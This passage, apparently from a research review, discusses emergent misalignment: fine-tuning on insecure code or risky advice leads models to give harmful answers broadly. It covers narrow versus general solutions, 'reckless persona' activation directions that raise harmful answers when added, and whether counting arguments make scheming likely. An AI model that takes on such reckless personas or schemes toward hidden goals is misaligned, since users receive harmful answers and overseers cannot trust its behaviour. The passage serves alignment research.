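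At least two solutions fit the insecure code. The model can behave badly only when writing code (the narrow solution) or behave badly in general (the general solution). Anna Soligo and others compared narrow and general solutions in 2026. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that Soligo's team found the general solution much easier to reach, as measured by efficiency and stability. Roughly, an efficient solution achieves a low loss with a weight change of small norm, and a stable one keeps its low loss when researchers disturb the weights. An implicit-bias theorist would expect gradient descent to favour a weight change of small norm, and a supporter of the volume hypothesis would expect it to favour a stable solution. The general solution did better on both measures, so the comparison can't distinguish between the two theories.

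Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues tried to reach a narrower solution by changing the path of training. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate. No run was clearly better behaved in general while fitting the advice equally well. This suggests low path dependence, but only for one model and dataset. The researchers also note that all the runs may have ended in the same minimum.

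*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) looked for the general solution in a 14-billion-parameter model before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same answers twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as reckless and once after one describing the speaker as careful. The differences in its activations pointed in similar directions for four unrelated topics. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced harmful answers from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers harmful.

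The relevant kind of simplicity may therefore depend on what a model has already learned. "Be reckless" is a short instruction for a model that already represents reckless speakers, but not for a network with random weights. Arguments that count random settings of the weights don't account for this dependence.

Nadaf also found that the total curvature of the loss along these directions was about seven times that along comparable random directions. High curvature means a narrow low-loss region, which counts against the simplest volume explanation. But it can also mean that a small change in the weights has a large effect on the outputs, and kernel theory predicts that gradient descent learns fastest in such directions. Nadaf measured curvature in the original model, not around the narrow and general solutions, so the result doesn't contradict the finding about stability.

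Other results make this evidence less clear. Removing the directions also eliminated the bad behaviour that the narrow data taught, so the experiment didn't produce a narrow solution. In Nadaf's own runs on insecure code, the models trained on the security-course version gave harmful answers slightly more often than the others. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found the misalignment considerably more brittle than earlier work implied, though response length largely explained why a few well-behaved examples seemed to undo it almost at once. According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the reason narrow data generalize so broadly "remains contested". A model that gives harmful answers on many topics also doesn't necessarily have a long-term goal, so these experiments are better evidence about narrow and broad solutions than about scheming.

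### Which conclusions depend on the theory

Some conclusions hold whichever theory of selection is right. If two goals lead to identical behaviour on every training example, a good fit to the data is no evidence for one over the other. The number of functions that fit the data is a poor guide to which function training will find, because none of the theories weights all functions equally. Training examples where the goals lead to different behaviour, such as levels with the coin moved, help select the intended goal if there are enough of them.

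Other conclusions change with the theory:

| Claim | Supported if | Undermined if |
|---|---|---|
| Schemers are likely because their goals are short | Training favours short code, and the machinery for scheming costs little | Training favours low frequency or little computation |
| Systems from similar training runs will have similar goals | The optimizer reaches one solution from most starting points, or one kind of solution fills most of the volume | Early differences persist, or several kinds have similar volumes |
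| Correcting a system's early proxies changes its final goal | Training is highly path-dependent | All paths lead to the same solution |

Rejecting the counting argument removes one reason to expect schemers, but it doesn't by itself make scheming unlikely. Belrose and Pope's figure of 0.1% also depends on their claims about frequency, shallow computation and the absence of a goal slot. Hubinger reaches his conclusion for both high and low path dependence, but it depends on a different assumption in each case. With low path dependence, code length must matter more than speed, and with high path dependence, long-term goals must be the easiest change for gradient descent to make.
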